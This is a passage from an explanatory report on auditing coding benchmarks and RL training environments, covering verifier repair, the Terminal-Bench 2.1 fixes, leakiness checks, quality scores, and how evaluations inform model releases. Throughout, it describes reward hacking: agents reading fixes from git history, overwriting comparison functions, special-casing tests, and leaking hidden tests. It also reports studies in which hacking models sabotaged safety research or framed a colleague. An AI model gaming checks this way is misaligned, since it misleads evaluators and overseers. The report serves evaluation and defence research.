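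On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the system used a model as the solver. After the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test blocked fake results but also rejected solutions that used a legitimate variation of the method. Zhong and colleagues treat all the lost passes as false rejections, although some may have been incorrect solutions that the old tests had wrongly accepted.

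### Using a weaker model to defend against a stronger one

Zeng and colleagues tried to block attacks without rejecting so much honest work. They began by moving the verifier into a separate container. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The system accepted an edit only if it passed three checks:

- A model reviewed the edit and found that it did not weaken the tests or change the task.
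- All the stored correct solutions still passed.
- A new solver passed the task without seeing the reference solution or the verifier's code.

The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attempted 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, both honestly and as an attacker. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so its attack rates are lower than the earlier figures, which gave the share of tasks hacked at least once in three attempts.

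| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate container and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Moving the verifier accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. The repairs did more against attackers that could read the verifier's code, but those attackers still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The honest pass rate ended 1.9 percentage points lower than it started, so the repairs may have caused a small rise in false rejections. Without the three checks, the honest pass rate fell by almost 22 points.

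The new solver found problems that replaying stored solutions had missed. In a task to build an image classifier, the fixer limited which files the system copied to the verifier. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the new solver's program needed `cli_tool.py`, which the system no longer copied. The system rejected the edit. The fixer then allowed that file as well and kept the protection against cheating.

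The results were less favourable on 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA. Opus 5's attack success rate without access to the verifier's code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, but honest pass rates also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zeng and colleagues included only tasks that Luna could solve, so their method might reject honest work more often on harder tasks, where a weak solver would find fewer of the valid approaches.

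Repeated repair also worked better than a single repair based on many attacks. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, an attacker replaced a comparison function from the NumPy library with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the next attacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the comparison directly into the tests. For the single repair, the fixer had seen only attacks on the unrepaired verifier, and the repaired verifier still relied on NumPy. Opus 5, which could read the verifier's code, hacked the verifier repaired once in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the one repaired repeatedly. Across the Terminal-Bench tasks, repeated repair cost about $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for a single repair.

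### Checking that a loophole is closed

After a repair, maintainers can replay the recorded attack to see whether it still works. If the agent can no longer reach the answer that way, Luo and colleagues call the result route closure. They also look for empirical channel closure, which means that no agent reaches the answer by any route in a set of new attempts. A repair can achieve the first without the second, as in the SWE-Bench Pro task where removing the fix from the git history left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the container.

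A sensible-looking edit may have no effect if the harness never uses the edited file. In Luo and colleagues' Ansible task, the identifier of the original fix appeared in a configuration field that the harness ignored, so deleting the identifier would not have stopped an agent from finding the fix in the git history.

New attempts also test whether the task is still solvable. Luo and colleagues do not consider a task ready for reuse if the attacks fail but no honest attempt passes. Even if every new attempt avoids the answer, the result covers only the models tested and the number of attempts they made.

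### Terminal-Bench 2.1

A task can break after release without anyone editing it, so maintainers may need to repeat these checks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its 89 tasks had passed human review, model-assisted review and deliberate attacks before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

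The repair process uses three agents. The first collects a task's files, past attempts and user reports. The second labels any fault and proposes a repair. The third challenges that judgment and runs the reference solution. The agents can only propose changes, and a human maintainer decides whether to accept them.

The resulting version 2.1 repairs 28 tasks. The audit newly identified 14 of these, and the others came from an earlier repaired edition by the AI developer Z.ai and from users' reports, with some overlap. The faults fall into three groups, and a task can have more than one:

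- **Mismatched instructions and tests (57% of the 28 tasks).** In one task, the verifier required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. The maintainers added the requirement to the instruction.
- **Drift (43%).** A software package, website or online service had changed since release. The maintainers removed the dependency where they could and otherwise fixed it to a particular version.
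- **Problems with the setting (29%).** Some tasks allowed too little time, memory or storage. The maintainers generally raised tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed.

Human review was necessary because many of the agents' flags did not lead to repairs. Measured against the final release, the process had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures imply that maintainers repaired 20 of the 35 tasks it flagged and another eight that it missed. Both figures may be too high, because the process helped maintainers choose which tasks to repair.

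Buchanan and colleagues also tried the process on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and had people review all 34. The process flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The process missed a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave different verdicts on the same work.

The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Across 19 combinations of model and agent software, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after the repairs was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. At most 15% of attempts at each of these five passed before the repair, and more than half passed afterwards. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version, perhaps because most of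 the repaired tasks were hard and some had become stricter.

The faults had also wasted computation. In an earlier conference version of their paper, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens spent on failed attempts at the changed tasks went to tasks that proved solvable in version 2.1.

### Treating benchmarks as maintained software

Buchanan and colleagues call the growing backlog of faults "benchmark maintenance debt". They argue maintainers should treat a benchmark like software, with numbered releases, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of changes. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* makes a similar case and describes how the team tracks versions with Harbor, its software for running agents. Dan and colleagues also recommend versioning because stronger agents expose new faults.

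Version numbers matter because an old release can stay in use after a repair. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page listed both 2.0 and 2.1 as active, so a score labelled only "Terminal-Bench 2" could come from either. The repairs alone might account for a difference of several points between two such scores.

The record should also include the time limit. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the usual time, most of a roughly 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. The slower harness had often run out of time on tasks it could solve. Raising a limit so that the reference solution can finish is a repair, but raising it further changes how much the benchmark rewards speed.

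A new version can still contain old faults. Rajan rebuilt 142 passing attempts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, mostly on tasks whose tests checked few of the stated requirements, and models judged that four of them should have failed. In one, the agent's program for drawing random samples from different probability distributions gave wrong results for skewed distributions, but the verifier tested only a standard bell curve. Version 2.1 of the benchmark did not fix the faults that let any of the four pass.

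## What changes when the environment is used for training?

When a developer tests a model in an environment, a false pass inflates the score but leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict is the reward, so a false pass makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. The model also makes far more attempts in training than in a typical evaluation, which gives it more chances to find a loophole.

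Suppose a model happens to use a loophole in one attempt out of 1,000, and the loophole works on every task. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with one attempt at each, the model has a 61% chance of never using the loophole. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, it would use the loophole about 100 times even if it learned nothing from doing so. Because each use is rewarded, the actual number would probably be much higher.

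### How a false pass affects learning

In one possible GRPO group of eight attempts at the sorting task, two correct sorts and a function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]` pass, and the other five attempts fail. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.3, so training reinforces the constant function as much as each correct sort. If only the constant function passes, training reinforces only that wrong answer.

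Some verifier errors do much less damage than others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors don't depend on what the model wrote, so the model can't learn to cause them, whereas systematic errors depend on the task and the answer, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

Researchers trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because a program can always calculate the right answer to such a problem, they could introduce one kind of error at a time into the verifier and still track the models' true accuracy.

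| Error in the verifier | Effect on real performance |
|---|---|
| Gives random wrong verdicts | Learning is slower, but the final level is similar |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Learning is slower, but the final level is similar |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Performance rises, then stalls below its normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Performance rises, then stalls below its normal level |
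| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Performance falls to almost zero |

The models avoided the false rejections by no longer using the rejected format. Similarly, a model training on the sorting task could learn to build a new list instead of sorting in place. This works only if the model can find a correct approach that the verifier accepts.

The false passes did more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward after about 50 steps, which left the model little to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. A model that started with "Certainly!" usually went on to do the arithmetic correctly, but one that used the word "python" wrote some code, made up its output and gave that number as the answer. Training therefore rewarded it for abandoning the arithmetic.

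An auditor can't predict these outcomes from the verifier's initial error rate. Performance could collapse even when false passes were very rare at the start. In another comparison, performance collapsed with a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but only plateaued with one that accepted them on both sides, even though the second verifier made more errors. Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves and used a single kind of arithmetic problem, so their results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are in real environments.

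### Checking an environment before training

AI laboratories build training environments for their own models, and research groups release collections of tasks along with the models they trained on those tasks. Developers can also publish and download environments through open hubs such as the Prime Intellect Hub.

The minimal checks on the reference solution and an empty attempt also apply to training environments. The open tool *rlenv_audit* audits environments from the Prime Intellect Hub more thoroughly. A user describes what they want to train, and a coding agent such as Claude Code runs six checks.

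| Check | What the agent examines |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the environment loads, its data are well formed and its reward function runs |
| Problem alignment | Whether the tasks, prompt and reward fit the user's stated goal |
| Reward design | Whether the reward separates good answers from bad ones |
| Latency | How long attempts take |
| Rollout quality | Whether real attempts show failures that the environment caused |
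| Contamination | Whether tasks match those in datasets that the user names |

For the reward-design check, the agent writes about 20 answers, including correct, wrong and oddly formatted ones. It runs them through the real reward function and compares each reward with its own judgment. EngiWorld's audit used a similar method, but people labelled the submissions. Twenty answers can reveal a reward function that accepts everything or rejects an unusual format, but they are unlikely to include an exploit that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts.

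The agent gives each check a score out of 10, and the tool averages them, counting latency and contamination at half weight. If any check fails outright, the whole audit fails. An environment can get a high score despite a known fault. In the tool's sample report, an environment for school mathematics scores 8.5, although it rejects correct answers that lack a particular box around the result. The tool's documentation reports no test of how many real faults the six checks find.

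A simpler check has better evidence behind it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same tasks. Before any training, Zhang had a small model attempt each task 16 times, then calculated the task's "leakiness", the share of attempts passing the MBPP tests that failed the MBPP+ tests.

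Leakiness predicted fairly accurately where the model would get undeserved rewards. The rank correlation between leakiness and the share of false passes during training was 0.80, and Zhang found similar correlations in two other model families. On tasks the check had marked leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of the false passes, although for some of those tasks the extra tests were at fault. The check requires a second, more thorough set of tests, which most environments lack. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show that a task has no false passes, and the attempts made during training revealed them on 74 tasks that had looked clean.

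Leakiness shows where rewards will be wrong but not how the model will respond to them. Arunkumar V (2026) tried to predict the response in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. The study used rules for granting or refusing access, for which a program can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies a decision. It trained models to cite the right reasons and weakened the verifier in seven ways, for example by giving it an outdated policy or replacing it with an LLM judge. An audit of the verifier and a short trial run measuring how often the reward reached its maximum together predicted which type of failure each training run would produce. The method relied on an exact list of correct reasons, so it would be hard to apply to ordinary coding tasks.

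### Wrong fixes in released training data

Auditors can also examine the attempts that a model learned from, as Rajan did for three public collections of coding attempts. The largest part of the audit covers SWE-smith, whose builders used 5,016 attempts to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests.

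Rajan reused the probes from the SWE-bench Verified audit to compare these patches with the reference fixes. Models then judged whether the patches that behaved differently were wrong.

| Training set | Patches checked | Different on a case the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | Not given | 9 (2.3%) |

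No person labelled any of these cases. For SWE-smith, the share of wrong fixes ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how disagreements between the first two model reviewers are resolved. A third model reviewed 40 of the 169 patches and agreed with the first reviewer on 90% of those 40. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be, because all the reviewers were Claude models and could share blind spots.

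Some of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith look like deliberate hacks. One patch special-cases the exact path the test checks. Another checks for the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. Others look more like careless work. One patch stops a login service from requiring a secure connection, and another leaves a program loading only 400 of its 589 components. A model that imitates these trajectories learns from both kinds.

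The 19.4% figure also includes many harmless differences, such as the order of items in a list. In 15 cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A developer who discarded every patch that differed from the reference would therefore lose some good examples.

The percentages do not show which of the three collections has the lowest share of wrong fixes. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples leave out patches that match the reference fix, so the share among all trajectories is probably a little lower than the share in the samples. These samples also come from only 12 and 5 projects, respectively. For NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan drew attempts from 229 projects but used a stricter rule to confirm errors. Eight more patches failed one of the two initial reviews and were not reviewed further. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the rate from 2.3% to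 4.4%.

Two of the confirmed errors in Open-SWE-Traces come from tasks whose tests check only unrelated work from the same pull request. A patch could earn the full reward without addressing the issue. Many different wrong patches could pass these tests, so repairing the tasks would be more useful than removing individual trajectories.

Rajan could carry out these audits because the builders had released the tasks and trajectories. Outside auditors can't do the same for Anthropic's production training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) had to build substitute environments to test one of the company's findings, because they did not know the details of the originals or of the rest of Anthropic's training process. Without the original tasks and trajectories, an outsider can't estimate how many of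 a laboratory's rewards went to incorrect work, or check how well the laboratory reviews its environments.

### How readily models learn a loophole

A loophole does harm in training only if the model finds it and starts to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems built to study when this happens. The set contains 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. Attempts are also checked by a secure verifier, and one that scores higher on the faulty verifier than on the secure one may be a hack.

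EleutherAI expected models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning, but Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters learned them very slowly. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine but faulty attempts that passed weak tests. The models hacked frequently only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

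EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of the new types. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

Knowing about a loophole beforehand greatly affects whether a model learns to exploit it during training. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most set-ups. In another experiment, the models knew about the loopholes only from artificial documents in their earlier training. Two Olmo models still learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

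Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, saw even faster learning with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt hinted at how to get past them. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking in nearly every attempt by the end of training, after only 24 steps. Honest solutions could not pass the tests, so the model had a much stronger incentive to cheat than in an ordinary environment. The speed of learning in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model would exploit a loophole that nobody had pointed out.

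### Effects on coding ability

Zhang tested whether weak tests make a model worse at coding. He trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. The only difference was that one copy earned its rewards from the original tests and the other from the extra MBPP+ tests. He registered his main predictions and methods in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

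Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The copy trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). He had decided in advance to accept the weak tests if he could rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so the weak tests met that standard.

This is good evidence against a large loss, but the standard was lenient. Training improved the models by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit. Zhang also compared two imperfect verifiers. He audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests and confirmed that the code was wrong in only 47.6% of them. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs or rejection of correct code.

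The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but there was little sign that the model was learning to exploit them. False passes made up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the start and the end of training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. In the task with the most persistent problem, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A later experiment with two other small models found no growth in false passes over 800 steps, although it could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

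Different kinds of loopholes probably explain at least part of the apparent conflict between these results and the collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed. A verifier that accepts any answer containing "python" rewards the same trick on every problem. A weak MBPP test accepts certain wrong answers to one task, but those answers are useless on the next, so training had no general trick to reinforce. Auditors should therefore worry more about a loophole in a shared grader than about the same number of false passes scattered over many tasks.

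Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. In Zhang's first model family, the copy trained on weak tests did 1.60 points worse on new tasks whose original tests were leaky. But a few tasks accounted for most of this gap, and the second family had a gap of similar size in the opposite direction. Zhang treats the result as exploratory.

### Effects on behaviour outside coding

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined a different kind of harm. They first told models about specific loopholes, either in the prompt or through artificial documents, and then trained them on some of Anthropic's coding environments, where those loopholes worked.

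Models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then shows many others.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict this finding, because he tested whether models could still write correct programs, not how they behaved elsewhere. His models' false passes also mostly seem to have come from ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, while Anthropic's models used known methods of cheating. Zhang points out that his false passes lack the association with cheating that seems to drive emergent misalignment, although his experiment could not test that explanation.

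MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to reduce the problem: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the models still hacked, but their bad behaviour largely stayed within the coding tasks. The effect of the same false passes can therefore depend on whether the model was told that hacking is acceptable.

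Attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues got their models to hack consistently, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. Among models that learned about the loopholes only from documents, the highest average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which the model could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules, and did so in 65% of cases. When the prompt described the loopholes instead, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack with little increase in misalignment. Golechha and colleagues also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, according to Jose and Stastny.

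Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, with no such increase in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level in those runs, and so did training on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. The second result is the most direct evidence here that repairing an environment can protect a model's wider behaviour. Their study used one model, and the researchers had told it about the loopholes, as in the Anthropic study.

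Jose and Stastny also tried to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment before training began. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model, on a scale where higher means more misaligned. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link instead.

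## How do audit findings affect what is released?

An audit can affect two decisions. The people who maintain or use an environment decide whether to keep, repair or drop it. A developer that tested a new model in that environment decides whether the results still support releasing the model. The developer may drop a faulty environment and still release the model if other tests support the release.

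### A score for keeping, fixing or dropping a task

A typical rule is to keep a task if the audit finds no serious fault, fix it if the fault can be removed without changing what the task measures, and drop it otherwise. OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench only kept or dropped tasks, while Dan and colleagues used all three options on SWE-Bench Pro.

Rajan turned the choice into a formula, the environment quality score (EQS):

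EQS = 0.35*V* + 0.30(1 − *H*) + 0.20*F*₁ + 0.15*D*

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The table works through one task with invented values.

| Term | What it measures | Example value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | How well the verifier separates correct patches from wrong ones | 0.60 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 |
| *H* | The share of an attacker's exploits that pass | 0.50 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
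| *F*₁ | How well an LLM judge's verdicts agree with the results of running the code | 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 |
| *D* | How much models could learn from the task, judged across several models | 0.40 | 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 |

The total is 0.56. Rajan keeps tasks that score above 0.70, fixes those that score from 0.40 to 0.70, and drops those below 0.40, so this task needs fixing. If new tests block every exploit and raise *V* to 0.80, the score rises to 0.78 and the task can stay. Of the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Rajan scored, 38 fell in the range for keeping, 11 for fixing, and one for dropping.

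### How an average can hide a serious fault

A task with perfect values for *V*, *F*₁ and *D* scores 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.73 even if 90% of exploits pass, so the rule keeps it. If every exploit passed, the task would score 0.70, the highest score in the range for fixing.

That combination is unlikely, because a verifier that accepts most exploits will probably also have a low *V*. But less extreme values can produce the same result. A task with *V* = 0.60 and *H* = 0.50 scores 0.71 if the other two terms are perfect, even though half of the exploits pass.

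The formula can also send a sound task for repair. For example, a task with *V* = 1, *H* = 0, *F*₁ = 0.2 and *D* = 0 scores 0.69. Its verifier has no known fault, but the LLM judge did badly on it and models could learn little from it. Editing the tests would not help with either problem.

Rajan's own results show that using the average left some hackable tasks in. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 tasks, but only eight of them were among the 11 marked for fixing. The rule dropped only one task, so at least two of the other three hacked tasks remained.

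The score also rose much more than the tasks improved. In the repair run that did not first check new tests against the reference solution, the mean score of the 11 tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.82 and ten of them passed the threshold for keeping a task, but execution confirmed only one repair. Rajan chose the weights in advance and used the score only to select tasks for repair, which is safer than using it to certify that a task is ready.

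With gates, by contrast, a task has to pass every check, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. A maintainer might also require, beyond the minimal checks, that no confirmed exploit passes. The task with *H* = 0.9 would fail that check.

Gates can also reject sound tasks. If a task must pass five independent checks, and each wrongly fails 5% of sound tasks, about 23% of sound tasks will fail at least one. It therefore makes sense to have a reviewer look at a task that fails a gate before dropping it. The number of tasks that fail the rule against exploits also depends on the attacker, since a stronger one would exploit more of them.

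Gates and averages can be combined. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes how agents' work is graded on FrontierCode, a set of 132 programming tasks. An attempt scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check; otherwise it scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important checks. An auditor could grade environments the same way, using gates to exclude tasks with serious faults and an average to rank the rest.

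### Retiring a benchmark

Users can also abandon an entire benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Its reasons were unfair tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training.

To measure contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details that could have come only from training. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's identifier alone. Repairing the tests would not have solved the contamination, because the models would still have memorized the fixes.

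OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a substitute. It had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But a benchmark with little contamination can still have bad tests. OpenAI retracted the recommendation in July after its second audit, less than five months after making it. It did not name another replacement, and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

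Artificial Analysis had already removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June and replaced it with DeepSWE. The index ranks combinations of models and agent software. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

After the index replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a new benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. It isn't clear how much of the change came from removing an unfair advantage, because the new benchmark also had different tasks.

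VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro and found Claude reading answers from the git history. Datacurve had an interest in that result, but Cursor and Scale AI found the same kind of copying in their own audits.

Other organisations responded to similar findings more mildly. In September 2026 Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page does not explain the label and still cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, a rate Epoch once described as relatively low. OpenAI's audit puts the share of seriously faulty tasks at 16.4% or more, although the two organisations may not have used the same standard. A warning label keeps the old results available for comparison, but readers must decide how far to discount them.

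The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, kept using SWE-Bench Pro. To close the leaks, it hid each project's git history until grading and blocked access to GitHub. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that these fixes may not cover every route to an answer. They also leave the unfair tests unchanged.

Evaluators may also stop running a benchmark because models score too well on it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Opus 5 led with 97% on 1 September 2026. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged seriously faulty. A near-perfect score is therefore not evidence that the tasks were sound.

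### Correcting scores without dropping the benchmark

Artificial Analysis also corrects individual results. Since August 2026 it has scored Terminal-Bench attempts that passed by reward hacking as zero. An LLM judge reads the full trajectory of each passing attempt, together with the task, its tests and its reference solution. Copying the answer from the internet gets a zero, but an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task keeps its score.

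The company publishes the share of attempts that passed and then lost their score in this way, but only after reviewing every passing attempt. This figure shows how much the correction matters. Like TestJack's audit, the review does not restore credit to correct work that the verifier rejected.

Terminal-Bench 4.1 corrected the verifiers of version 4.0 but kept the same instructions and working environments, so Artificial Analysis could apply the new verifiers to the saved work instead of running the agents again. An attempt kept its old score if the new verifier couldn't grade it, or if the score changed only because the verifier's results varied between runs. The corrected results may therefore include a few verdicts from the old verifiers.

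Frequent corrections make scores harder to compare over time. Between May and November 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced or regraded all three parts of its index, so an agent's score could change even if the agent stayed the same.

### How evaluations inform a model's release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards it needs. The framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI cites these decisions as one reason it audits its coding benchmarks, because a flawed evaluation can distort the case for a model's safety.

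OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company decided to release a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement, and then designed safeguards for those levels. Its Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about the safeguards to make a recommendation, and the company decided that the safeguards were sufficient for general release.

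In this process, false rejections can be more dangerous than false passes. To rule out Critical cyber ability, OpenAI had Sol look for serious vulnerabilities in widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in a standard configuration. If the verifier had wrongly rejected a working exploit, OpenAI might have assigned the model too low a capability level and released it with too few safeguards.

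A false pass can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) warns that untrustworthy scores may lead developers to withhold models.

Evaluations can change how a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its Astra model, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI later planned to release Astra but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. It attributed this to the model's growing abilities, not to a faulty grader.

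### Corrected evaluations in system cards

The clearest sign of an audit in the GPT-5.6 card is that OpenAI dropped OPQA, an older test of AI self-improvement, after a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. OpenAI also dropped another evaluation because scores had become too high to be informative, and it introduced a broader set of tests. One asks models to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

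Unsolvable problems lower the highest possible score, so OPQA would have understated what models could do. Removing it was a cautious correction. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected, or whether they had influenced its assessment of any earlier model.

OpenAI also corrects for a known weakness in HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions. Longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 64.1 to 60.5. The older GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, and its score fell from 48.0 to 39.6.

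Some corrections appear after a release. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the card with tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model ignore its instructions. Some of these tests used an updated set of environments, whose grading OpenAI had made less ambiguous and harder to hack.

Developers also differ in how they score attempts that involved cheating. OpenAI gives these attempts a reward of zero in a test where models have to improve another model's training. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic excluded attempts with validation problems from its final scores, and people checked every attempt that received full marks. In one of the hacks the notes describe, the model ran the same code repeatedly to try to get a lucky measurement.

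### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring a cheating attempt as zero rather than leaving it out can greatly change a result. METR (2026) found this in June when it was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon before the model's release. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

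A simplified example shows why this matters so much. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 16 hours. It passes three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. Its time horizon, *h*, can be calculated by setting its pass rate equal to the simple success curve used earlier, *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the task's length in hours. The table compares this example with METR's results, which come from fitting a curve to many tasks.

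| Treatment of cheating | Pass rate in the example | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | METR's 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 7 (43%) | 12 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 hours | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

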